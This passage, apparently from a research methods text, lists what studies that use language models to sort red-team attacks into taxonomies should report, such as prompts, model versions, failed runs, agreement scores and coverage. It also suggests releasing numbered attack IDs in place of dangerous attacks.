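- the full text of every prompt, the exact version of each model and the dates of use, and all settings, including temperature, seeds, and the number or minimum size of groups
- the number of runs started and the number that failed, with the rule for excluding a run (in their main experiment, Bagal and colleagues requested 210 answers and got 196 valid ones)
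- the complete taxonomy from every run, with the members of each category
- separate agreement scores for seed, prompt and model, for both members and names, with the baseline and the uncertainty over runs
- the number of runs in which each category appeared, broken down by prompt and model, including categories that appeared only once
- the share of attacks that received no category
- the rule for combining the runs, every change that people made afterwards, and a version number for the final taxonomy

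If a human-made taxonomy exists for the same material, three measures from Yi and colleagues are also useful: the share of human categories that match a generated one, the share of generated categories that match no human one, and the average similarity of the generated categories to one another. The last measure shows whether a long list contains redundant categories.

Some red-team attacks are too dangerous to publish, but researchers can replace each attack with a number and publish which numbers each run put in the same category. Others could then recalculate the adjusted Rand index and the consensus table without seeing the attacks, although they could not judge whether the category names fit.
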